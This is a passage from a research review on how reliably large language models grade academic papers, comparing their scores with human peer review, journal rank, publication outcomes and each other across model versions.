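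Other evidence points to low agreement. For numerical ratings, Bornmann and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.34, so differences between manuscripts explain roughly a third of the variation in ratings. Gong and colleagues asked 48 journal editors and board members and 174 junior researchers in management to sort pitches into four tiers. Kappa within the panels was only 0.03 to 0.05, though these raters had much less information than a referee with a full paper. In an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, cited by Baumann and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

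Matching reviewers to submissions more closely may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They examined several factors, including reviewers' experience, their expertise and the research area, and found that most had only small effects on agreement.

Noise in human scores could also help explain why AI scores match one another better than they match human scores, but it probably isn't the only reason. If AI graders and people measured the same quality and differed only through random error, the expected correlation between their scores would be about √(0.49 × 0.34) = 0.41, where 0.49 is the reliability of the AI scores and 0.34 is that of the human scores. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, so the models seem to share some standards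 or biases that people do not. Still, the human reliability figure comes from journals instead of conferences, and a simulation with 60 papers leaves a wide margin of error.

### When AI reviews beat expert reviews

A grader's written comments can also be useful, even if its scores are unreliable. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The human reviews were unusually good, judging by a survey in which 65 of the 74 authors who responded rated theirs as high or very high quality.

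Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no other tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared each human review with the AI review of the same manuscript. Models can favour whichever text comes first, so King and Worthington ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same review won both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and GPT-5.5's choice in the other two changed with the order. One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134, without an explanation, but the difference hardly affects the result.

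Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without having read the manuscripts, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. With so few judgements, the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 95%. In a separate check of claims against the manuscripts, the AI reviews written without tools were wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) and the human reviews in 152 of 956 (15.9%).

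The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to using one AI to judge another because models think alike. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this problem. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in AI style or compared only reviews of similar length, so a preference for AI prose is an unlikely explanation. But two models may also share ideas about what a reviewer should notice, and rewriting the prose does not change those ideas. The editors' choices are better evidence on that point, because the editors are people and did not know that an AI had written one of the reviews.

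Li's second objection is that the editors could not judge scientific depth without reading the papers closely. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that King and Worthington ran a check in which the judge had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. However, that judge was again an AI. Li also points out that no study has tested AI reviews in a realistic journal process, where authors must answer every comment. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews, but the evidence Li cites is more mixed. In one study, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In a much larger trial at the AAAI-26 conference, survey respondents preferred AI reviews on six of nine criteria, although they complained of nitpicking, verbosity and weak judgement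 of the big picture.

The sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, draws on other critics to argue that the sample contained little qualitative research, that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects, and that a language model chose the dimensions for comparing reviews, which were not checked against dimensions chosen by people. The last objection applies to the separate results for areas such as methods and framing, but applies less to the overall ranking, which the judge based on the two reviews alone. The other two limit how far the results apply outside quantitative social science. Erz also credits King and Worthington with handling confidential manuscripts carefully and running many checks on their results, and says that language models are excellent at reviewing papers. Erz disagrees more deeply with the idea that they should therefore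 replace people.

King and Worthington revised their paper on October 28, the day after Erz's post and three days before Li's, adding a section of robustness checks and a discussion of remaining threats to their conclusions. They did not test whether the reviews improved the papers or led to better acceptance decisions. RapidPeer also instructs its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can help authors revise a draft, but little evidence on whether a grader's score should decide what a journal publishes. Turner reads the study the same way and would leave that decision to an accountable editor.

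### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether a grader shows good judgement when its scores follow journal rank. Pataranutaporn and colleagues treat scores that rise steeply with rank as a strength, and Gong and colleagues train their graders to produce them. Baumann and colleagues deny that journal rank or any similar benchmark measures true quality. They cite a review of past NeurIPS decisions in which referees' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with later citations. Lu and colleagues also use journals' decisions as a benchmark, but ask which of a grader's judgements match those decisions.

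The views also differ on what newer models could change. If new graders disagreed less, an editor would have less reason to choose between them, but Baumann and colleagues would worry that the graders were making the same mistakes. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues expect a general model to judge importance well just because it is newer.

Hiding authors' identities removes one source of bias, but it may not be enough. In the model by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the grader sees no names, but the editor still gives famous authors a bonus in the final decision. The trained graders of Gong and colleagues do not see names either. But if journals have favoured famous authors, some of those authors' papers will be in higher tiers than they deserve, and the graders will learn from those labels.

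AI-written papers create a different problem for each approach. A separate detector, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose, helps only if it can tell AI writing from weak human writing. Lu and colleagues rely partly on exposition, which authors can now easily improve with AI, so clear writing may become a poorer sign of careful research. A grader trained on past journal articles may misjudge papers in a style that was rare when those articles appeared.

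Finally, the views differ on how much calibration can fix. An editor can correct a difference in severity by giving each grader its own cut-off, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest. Separate cut-offs don't help when two graders rank the same papers differently or make the same mistake. Fine-tuning can change the ranking, but the new ranking will only be as good as the journal decisions the grader learned from.

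## Does tracking journal rank show good judgement?

An editor who chooses a grader because its scores fall steeply with journal rank is assuming that the slope measures how well the grader recognises good research. But a grader could produce the same slope by responding to anything in the text that differs between strong and weak journals. Suppose its score depends on a paper's quality and on its polish:

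score = *w*₁ × quality + *w*₂ × polish + error.

The average gap in score between papers from high- and low-ranked journals is then

gap = *w*₁ × (gap in quality) + *w*₂ × (gap in polish).

Suppose papers from better journals are one unit higher in both quality and polish. Grader C adds 0.6 points per unit of quality and ignores polish, so it scores these papers 0.6 points higher than the others. Grader D adds 0.2 points per unit of quality and 0.6 per unit of polish, so it scores them 0.8 points higher. D has the steeper gradient, although it responds to quality only a third as strongly as C. Length, topic or a memory of where the paper appeared could have the same effect as polish.

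### Memory and the text-exposure test

Pataranutaporn and colleagues hid the journals and mostly chose papers newer than the graders' training data, so the graders are unlikely to have been trained on the published articles. But economists often list a forthcoming paper and its journal on their websites months before publication, and a model with later training data is more likely to have been trained on such a list. LLaMA's training data ended in December 2023 and Claude's in July 2024. Claude's scores also rise more steeply with journal rank, as we would expect if the models remembered where papers were due to appear, although the two models differ in many other ways.

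The text-exposure test is better evidence against memory. Gemma's grades followed journal rank clearly only once it had half of each paper, far more than it would need to recognise one. But the test doesn't show what Gemma responds to in the body of a paper. More text gives a grader more of the argument and evidence, but also more of the prose style and a better idea of how many extra checks the authors ran.

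The flat line at low exposure is also hard to interpret. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cut each paper by percentage, so 1% was about 180 words for an average paper in the *American Economic Review* and 84 for one in the *Journal of Wine Economics*. Gemma may have given nearly everything a 3 because a fragment is hard to grade, rather than because the opening of a paper contains no sign of its quality.

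Other work suggests that a complete abstract contains such signs. Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 107,212 articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise in which expert panels score the work of British university departments. ChatGPT's scores rose with the experts' scores in 33 of 34 fields. Thelwall still calls ChatGPT's scores guesses, because it had only the abstract and did worse with the full text. Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025), in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, describe the results from abstracts and full texts as similar, and also call the scores "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". Gemma's need for the full text may therefore be specific to Gemma or to how the experimenters cut the papers.

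Thelwall's study also shows how a grader can track the standing of a group of articles without judging each article well. The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so Thelwall compared ChatGPT's scores with the average REF score for each article's department. Before the destruction, Thelwall had calculated how strongly the experts' scores for individual articles correlated with those averages. A grader that gave every article the same score as the experts would have exactly that correlation, but in one field ChatGPT's was higher. Thelwall suggests that some strong departments may work in specialities that ChatGPT rates highly whatever the quality of the article.

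Because journals specialise, a grader's preference for certain topics or methods could produce part of the slope, even within a field. A preference for one field over another, such as finance over labour economics, can't explain the gradients within fields. Within finance, for example, Gemma rated papers from the *Journal of Finance* (7th in the sample) above those from the *Journal of Corporate Finance* (42nd). But the fields in the 2025 experiment are broad. Gemma also rated papers from the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* (10th), which covers many subjects, above those from the *Journal of Health Economics* (38th), which covers only health, and both journals count as applied microeconomics.

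### Complex prose and long abstracts

Style is another rival explanation, and the evidence comes from the same British articles. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) measured how difficult 99,277 abstracts were to read. Its main measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. ChatGPT's scores rose with difficulty in 23 of the 34 fields. The experts' departmental averages rose with difficulty in only nine fields and fell in six, including education and politics.

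Departmental averages hide differences between articles, which weakens any correlation with those averages. Kousha and Thelwall therefore also used scores for individual articles, 500 in each of six health and life science fields. In clinical medicine, reading difficulty had a correlation of 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.12 with the human scores, but the human scores here were Thelwall's own estimates and so represent one person's judgement. In several medical and scientific fields where ChatGPT's scores clearly rose with reading difficulty, citation rates had a weaker and usually negative relationship with difficulty.

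The results for abstract length were less uniform. ChatGPT's scores rose with length in 22 fields, including history and philosophy, and fell in seven, including clinical medicine. The departmental averages fell with length in 12 fields and rose in three.

Kousha and Thelwall did not rewrite any abstracts, so they can't show that difficult prose causes higher scores. Ambitious research may need more technical words. But one of the three OpenAI models whose scores they averaged, GPT-4o mini, also graded the 1,220 economics papers. The economics experiment adjusted for the length of each paper but not for the difficulty of its prose. If leading economics journals publish harder prose than minor ones, part of the gradient could be a reward for style. Part could also be a reward for method. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of tourism research which reported that ChatGPT tended to give higher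 scores to papers with complex statistics and lower scores to surveys.

### How well journal rank measures quality

Even a grader that responded only to quality would not follow journal rank exactly, because journals make mistakes. Oswald (2006), in *An Examination of the Reliability of Prestigious Scholarly Journals*, took one issue from each of six economics journals and counted the citations that their articles, about 100 in total, had received in the 25 years since 1981. Average citations followed the ranking. Articles in the *American Economic Review* averaged 68 citations and those in *Econometrica* 63, compared with 30 in the *Economic Journal* and 7 in the *Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics*.

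Individual articles varied much more. The median article in the top two journals had about 22 citations, and eight of the 49 articles in the other four journals (16%) had more than that. Across all six journals, 15 articles had been cited once or never. Oswald concludes that a journal's name is a poor guide to a single article but may be accurate enough for judging a university department over a decade or two.

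These figures also give a rough idea of how steep a gradient should be. If citations, on a suitable scale, followed bell curves of equal width in both groups of journals, an overlap of 16% would mean that a random article from the top two journals has more citations than a random article from the other four about 76% of the time. The three leading graders in the 2025 experiment placed a paper from the top 25 journals above one from the bottom 25 about 70% to 73% of the time, so their gradients are no steeper than real differences in quality could explain. A gradient much steeper than the 76% benchmark would be a warning sign, because even a perfect judge of papers would disagree with the journals fairly often. The benchmark is crude, because it rests on 49 articles from less prestigious journals and because citations may themselves favour articles in famous journals.

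Some of the error in journal rank is also systematic. In *Merit or networks?*, Ning Li (2026) followed 6,208 economics working papers from 2010–2015 to see which journals published them. Li estimated how much a paper's placement depended on factors including the quality of its idea, the quality of its execution and its authors' connections to editors and other well-placed economists. A model trained on publication records scored the ideas without seeing the authors' names.

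Together, the measured factors explained only about a fifth of the variation in whether a paper reached a top-five or leading specialist journal. Execution made up 37% of the explained part, connections 24% and the trained model's idea score 16%. Connections made up 15% of the explained variation in whether any ranked journal published the paper, but 39% in whether a top-five journal did. Among papers whose ideas the trained model rated only "fair", 1.9% of those by unconnected authors reached a top-five journal, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors.

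A similar difference appeared when Li replaced the trained model's scores with those of a general model, so the difference doesn't depend on training a grader on journal decisions. But the connections weren't randomly assigned, and connected authors may write papers that are better in ways neither model detects. If the effect of connections is real, a fair grader that can't see who wrote the papers should follow journal rank less closely near the top than further down.

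Li also found that the factors that predict citations differ from those that predict publication in a good journal. With the other factors held fixed, papers one standard deviation higher on execution had roughly 80% more citations, compared with 13% more for the trained model's idea score. The general model's score helped to predict the journal but had no clear relationship with citations, so a grader that tracks journal rank isn't necessarily tracking how much other researchers will use a paper.

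### Predicting publication in advance

Another weakness of the 2025 experiment as a test of judgement is that its graders read papers that referees and editors had already improved. An article in a leading journal has usually been through demanding revisions, and a grader may be responding to their effects. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the versions of finance papers presented at conferences in 2024, then waiting to see which papers the three leading finance journals would publish within two years.

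They collected 363 papers from the annual meeting of the American Finance Association and six meetings of the National Bureau of Economic Research. They used 276 in the main analysis, after excluding a poster session for doctoral students and four papers with missing author data or possible leaks. The leading journals published 18 of them (6.5%).

Papers that GPT-4o scored higher were more likely to be among the 18. A paper with an overall score one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published, an increase equal to 44% of the 6.5% base rate. This estimate controls for the paper's length, the number of authors, the conference series, and the authors' university, publication record and editorial posts. Its 95% range is about 0.3 to 5.5 points, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice as large as the estimate.

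The table below shows how well each of the model's scores predicted publication. Each number is the change in the log odds of publication for a one-standard-deviation increase in the score, so 0.69 means the odds double. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. For the accounting papers, the outcome is publication in one of the three leading accounting journals.

| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with referee guide | GPT-5 | GPT-4o, accounting papers |
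|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.50* | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.56* |
| Correctness | 0.69* | 0.76* | 0.68* | 1.51* |
| Exposition | 0.67* | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| Originality | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| Significance | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.39 | −0.24 |

In finance, GPT-4o's scores for correctness and exposition each predicted publication better than its overall score did. Its scores for originality and significance did not predict publication, and they were almost uncorrelated with its correctness score (0.05 and −0.08), so GPT-4o was not simply repeating one general impression of each paper in every score. Lu and colleagues conclude that the overall score mixes useful judgements with useless ones.

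Lu and colleagues then tried to improve the model's judgement of importance by placing the full referee guide by Berk and co-authors before the prompt. The originality and significance scores still had no predictive value, and the overall score no longer predicted publication. They suggest that the guide described what to look for but did not make the model able to find it.

With the guide, the result for exposition also fell from 0.67 to 0.01, even though the model and the papers were the same. Either the guide changed how GPT-4o scored clarity, or the original result was partly luck. The result for correctness held under both prompts, so it is more dependable.

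### GPT-4o against GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, graded correctness more strictly than GPT-4o, giving all 276 papers lower scores, by an average of 1.74 points out of 10. It also graded originality and significance slightly lower, by 0.29 and 0.22 points. Yet its average overall score was the same as GPT-4o's, 81.9 out of 100, so an editor who looked only at overall scores would miss the difference in strictness.

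Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5 shows the same split between correctness and importance. Its correctness score predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance were not statistically significant predictors at the 5% level. The evidence for a split is weaker than with GPT-4o, because the estimate for significance is positive and its 95% range, about −0.2 to 1.0, includes the estimate for correctness. GPT-5 may judge importance somewhat better than GPT-4o did, but the sample is too small to tell.

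Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, which leaves it little room to work through a paper before answering. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do with more reasoning, and their conclusion that the newer model "inherits rather than solves" the problem is too strong.

### Memory and reputation in the finance study

Lu and colleagues checked more directly than the 2025 experiment did whether the model remembered the papers. GPT-4o's training data ended on October 1, 2023, and the first of the published papers went online on October 28. Information could still have leaked earlier, for instance if an author's website said that a journal had invited a revision. They therefore asked the model about the status of each paper, and it usually answered that it did not know.

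When GPT-4o had the title and authors, it claimed that about 10% of the papers had already been published. These claims look like guesses, because it made them for 10.4% of the papers that stayed unpublished and only 7.4% of those that did appear in a journal. Adjusting for the claims lowered the estimate for the overall score only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47. GPT-5 had newer training data and named the correct journal for four papers. The researchers dropped two of these from the whole analysis because they had been submitted or were online before that data ended.

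Such questions detect only what a model can state. A model trained on several admiring references to a working paper might score it higher as a result, even with no information about its publication. The results show a faint sign of something similar, as GPT-4o gave scores 0.41 standard deviations higher to the papers it believed were published. That belief did not help predict which papers the journals took, so it can't explain the main finding.

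Reputation may also have influenced the scores, since the model could read the authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements. However, the authors' university, record and editorial posts did not predict publication in this sample, so merely rewarding famous authors would have done little to improve the model's predictions. The score seemed to predict publication less well for teams consisting only of early-career researchers, about whom an editor has the least other information, but there were only 30 such papers and the difference could be chance.

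### What 18 published papers can show

The small number of published papers limits every result in the study. The main regressions estimate the effects of seven factors from 18 publications, but a common rule of thumb is to have about ten publications per factor. The result for correctness only just passes the 5% test, so a different decision on one or two papers could have changed it. The accounting check has 41 papers and only five publications. Its estimates are large but very uncertain, and the one for originality (0.90) is too imprecise to show that originality doesn't matter in accounting.

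The selection of papers could also make importance look less predictive than it is. The conference organisers had already chosen the papers, probably partly for importance. If they removed most of the unimportant work, the remaining papers would differ less in importance, and even a good judge of it would have trouble predicting which ones the journals would take.

The two-year deadline also matters. Of the 276 papers, 249 had not appeared in any journal by then, and many finance papers need more than five years. A paper that is nearly finished when presented will tend to be more correct and clearer, and will also be published sooner. Correctness and exposition might therefore partly predict how soon a journal publishes a paper, while originality predicts whether it is eventually published. Lu and colleagues note that the short window probably makes their estimates too small, but it may not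 affect all four scores equally.

Even so, Li's much larger sample gives some support to the finding about correctness, because execution was the largest measured influence on placement. The match isn't exact, because Li's measure of execution also includes a paper's contribution. The two studies differ on ideas. Li's general model scored short summaries of each paper's question and contribution, and its scores helped to predict placement. Either general models can judge ideas to some extent when the papers vary more, or they recognise the kinds of topic that leading journals tend to publish.

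### What a gradient says about a grader

A flat gradient is stronger evidence against a grader than a steep one is in its favour. Papers in leading journals are better on average by almost any measure, so a grader that scores them the same as papers from minor journals is probably missing something, unless, like LLaMA, it gives nearly every paper close to the maximum. A steep gradient shows only that the grader responds to something correlated with journal rank. Memory is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gradients in the 2025 experiment, but we can't tell from the evidence how much they reflect quality rather than style, topic or the effects of earlier revision.

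For this reason, small differences in gradient are a poor way to choose between graders. Claude might have a slightly steeper gradient than GPT-4o mini because it judges rigour better or because it gives higher scores for longer sentences, and the gradient wouldn't show which. A gradient across 100 journals also doesn't show that a grader can choose between two strong papers, which is the harder decision for an editor at a leading journal. The finance study is closer to that task, and its useful information came mainly from the judgement of correctness.

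Comparing papers *within* a journal tier gives a more direct test, because a grader can't score well just by recognising the tier. Li did this and found that the trained model's idea score still weakly predicted citations. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no such test for their four graders, and the papers they used were too new for citations to mean much. Human ratings are available sooner than citations. The Unjournal's *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* compares models' ratings with those of human evaluators instead of journal rank. Human evaluators disagree with one another, so that comparison needs several per paper.

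## Do the models of 2026 still disagree with one another?

Models newer than the four graders in the 2025 experiment still differ in how severely they grade. Studies from 2026 find gaps as wide as the one between LLaMA and GPT-4o mini, sometimes between two versions of the same model. The newer models appear to agree more about which of two papers is better.

### Eleven models sort 120 research pitches

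Gong and colleagues tested eleven leading models of March 2026 on management research, along with graders they had trained themselves. The 120 pitches came from articles published in 19 journals after June 30, 2025, with 30 from each of four journal tiers. Each model sorted every pitch into a tier eight times. The researchers prompted the models to judge novelty and usefulness as a senior scholar would, and defined the tiers by those two qualities, from exceptional (strong on both) to limited (lacking both).

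The eleven models placed 31.1% of the pitches correctly on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 38.8%. A test found no significant differences in accuracy among the models (p = 0.57). With only 120 pitches, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

The models had this low accuracy for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in the "strong" tier. Grok 4.1 Fast and Seed 2.0 Pro put too many in the top two tiers. Six of the eleven models never used the "limited" tier. GPT-5.5, which Gong and colleagues added in May, used only the two middle tiers and placed 27.1% of pitches correctly.

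Habits like these limit a model's accuracy, however well it can tell good pitches from bad ones. Opus 4.6 rated about 104 pitches "strong", when only 30 belonged there. Even if those 104 included all 30 strong pitches and it rated the other 16 correctly, it would have scored 46 out of 120, or 38%.

Comparing two pitches doesn't require a scale. Gong and colleagues gave some of the models 300 pairs of pitches, half of them from neighbouring tiers. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the pitch from the higher tier in 74.0% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.3% and GPT-5.2 in 78.7%, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, did so in 76.0%. General models can therefore often recognise which of two pitches comes from the better journal, but they are bad at giving a pitch the right label.

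Models can be similarly accurate and still choose different pitches. Two graders that are each right 76% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on only about 64% of pairs.

The wording of the tiers may have made the labels harder to apply. Every pitch came from a published article, so few of them probably lacked both novelty and usefulness, and a model that followed the description literally would rarely choose "limited". But when Gong and colleagues tried another prompt that defined the tiers by lists of journals, the general models still did much worse than the trained ones. GPT-5.5 also did no better with extended reasoning, placing 31.2% of pitches correctly with it and 32.3% without it across all eight social sciences.

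People also struggled with the tiers. On average, the 48 editors and board members placed 36.2% of pitches in the correct tier, and the 174 junior researchers placed 31.7%. The senior panel's majority vote was correct for 41.6% of pitches, excluding 31 ties. The panel's agreement on exact tiers was close to chance, but it rose to 0.31 (where 1 is perfect) on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Like the models, the experts seem to roughly agree on how the pitches rank but disagree about where one tier ends and the next begins.

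### What the trained models learned

Four models trained on the publishing record in management each placed between 55.0% and 59.2% of the field's pitches correctly. The best was Qwen3-4B, the smallest of those with a published size. In other fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, with 69.5% in economics. On the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, the trained models were correct 94.6% of the time across the eight fields.

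Much of this gain seems to come from learning to use the scale. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the four tiers from about chance to 55.0%, but its accuracy on pairs only from 76.0% to 84.3%.

A model can learn to predict a journal's tier without learning to judge quality, because journals differ in subject and style as well as in standards. Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation because, if surface cues were enough, the untrained models would have done better than chance. But an untrained model may not know which cues go with which tier, and training teaches it that. When the prompt named journals, the general models often did use such cues, listing the journals in their reasoning and then matching the pitch to one by topic and style. Gong and colleagues counted this as leakage and excluded that prompt from the main comparison. The trained models give a label with no reasoning,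 so nobody can see whether they do the same.

Further tests in management give mixed evidence. When Gong and colleagues cut each pitch to a short statement of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so nano probably relied on the form of the longer pitches. In seven other fields, the management-trained GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% accuracy. Most of what it had learned was therefore specific to management, which could mean the field's standards or merely the topics its journals tend to publish.

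The standards for the tiers also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles, and it used "exceptional" about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues think the leading journals have become harder to get into, and they recommend regular retraining.

### Acceptance rates on the same papers

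Models differ just as much in how severely they grade complete papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares models' ratings of 150 ICLR papers, each shown with a statement that the authors had used no AI. On the conference's ten-point scale, Claude Haiku averaged 3.95 and rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher. Claude Sonnet averaged 4.29 and rated 17% that highly. Google's Flash model averaged 8.08 and rated 96% that highly, while its Pro model averaged 7.73 and did so for 99%. ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions in 2026.

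Models from a single company can also disagree this much. In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from an open dataset. GPT-5 and o3 accepted roughly 67%, about as many as the human reviewers had. The other four (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) accepted more than 98%.

An editor can correct for a generous grader by raising the cut-off, but only if the grader's scores separate good papers from bad ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares the scores that accepted and rejected ICLR papers received. The gap between the two groups was about half as large in GPT-5's scores as in human scores. A Llama and a Qwen model showed almost no gap, so no cut-off would make their scores useful for predicting the conference's decisions.

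### One version later

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current models. It audits twenty models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between February and November 2026. In November, each model reviewed the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, before the conference had made its decisions. The models used the official form, which runs from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and were prompted neither to inflate nor to deflate their scores. The table shows, for some of the models, the share of papers each rated 3 or 4.

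| Grader | Papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% |
| Human reviewers | 31% of reviews |

Opus 5.5 is only seven months newer than Opus 4.6. Because the first comparison covered only 24 papers, Guo repeated it on 183 randomly drawn submissions. Opus 4.6 passed 62% of them and Opus 5.5 passed 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had passed, and passed none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. On 60 random submissions, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen passed 15%.

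Guo then tried to close the gap between the two Opus versions by stating in the prompt that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asking for ratings to match. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

To find the source of the difference, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews of 79 papers, then had each version rate the remaining critiques. The total gap in acceptance was 51 points. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer version's lowered acceptance by 35 points, averaged across the two raters. Another 30 points arose because the older version, Opus 4.6, was much more generous in its own reviews than its critiques alone would justify. The newer version rated the same critiques slightly more favorably than the older one did, which reduced the gap by 14 points.

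Opus 5.5 is harsher partly because it finds more to criticise. After another model had rewritten the critiques in neutral language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and judged that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. If that check is right, Opus 5.5 finds about twice as many real problems as Opus 4.6. That would make its low ratings easier to defend, although many small faults are a poor reason to reject a paper.

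Changing a model's version affects how it ranks papers less than it affects its verdicts. Guo also asked each model for the paper's percentile among all submissions. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 differed by 44 percentage points in acceptance rate on 57 papers, but their percentiles for those papers had a rank correlation of 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so changing the version alters the order somewhat. Rankings were less stable in other product lines. Two versions of OpenAI's small Luna model correlated at only 0.10, though on just 24 papers.

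Asking a model for a percentile also yields information that its rating doesn't, as comparing pairs did for the general models in management. On 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known outcomes, GPT-6 Astra's ratings were no better than chance at distinguishing accepted papers from rejected ones, but it gave a random accepted paper a higher percentile than a random rejected one about 72% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon scored the accepted paper higher 84% of the time with ratings and 92% with percentiles.

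The models still differ in how well they tell outstanding papers from ordinary ones. Guo had them review award-winning papers from leading conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. Gemini 4 Argon placed the award papers at a median percentile of 77 and the ordinary submissions at 58. GPT-6 Astra placed the award papers at 59 and the ordinary submissions at 58, and it rated 18 of 20 award papers as rejections. Guo has registered tests of whether the percentiles predict the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on December 16, 2026.

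### How much is noise between runs?

Some disagreement between graders is noise, because even a single model can score the same paper differently each time. In the largest measurement of this noise, Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten reviews of each paper under identical conditions. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%.

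Voss treats this as a basic failure of reliability, but ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94% of the time would produce ten identical scores for only about 54% of papers (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). In the same study, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model, though one point can still change the decision on a paper near the cut-off.

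Scores differ much more between models than between runs of the same model. For four of the six models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, scores for the same paper varied by only about half a point between runs, whereas the average ratings from Claude Haiku and Google's Flash in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* were more than four points apart. Guo found the same pattern in verdicts. Rerunning Opus 4.6 switched one paper between rejection and acceptance, and rerunning Opus 5.5 also switched one, but replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 switched 15 of 22. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least consistent of the four models that Guo reran, with five papers switching, but replacing it with Gemini 4 Hydrogen switched 17 of 24.

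A grader can also be consistent because it rejects nearly everything. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents work on open scientific problems, compares two models as judges of the agents' work. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs to 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. But no submission got past the second of GPT-6 Astra's three requirements, so its overall grades had little room to vary. Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on the individual items of the marking scheme, but its disagreements between runs more often fell on items that decided whether a submission passed.

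### Models against paid experts

For economics and other social sciences, the best comparison with people comes from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers publicly. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same papers and instructions as the experts. Both were asked to give percentile ratings on seven criteria, each with a 90% interval, and to predict the journal tier. Anyone can later check the prediction against where the paper appears, but Klotzbücher and colleagues note that this tests a forecast of publication, not a judgement of quality.

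The main results compare GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 45 papers with those of experts. GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings averaged 80.6, compared with 74.2 for the experts, and avoided the extremes of the scale. The rank correlation between two experts rating the same paper was 0.43 (0.38 in one of the study's figures), while GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the experts' average was 0.52.

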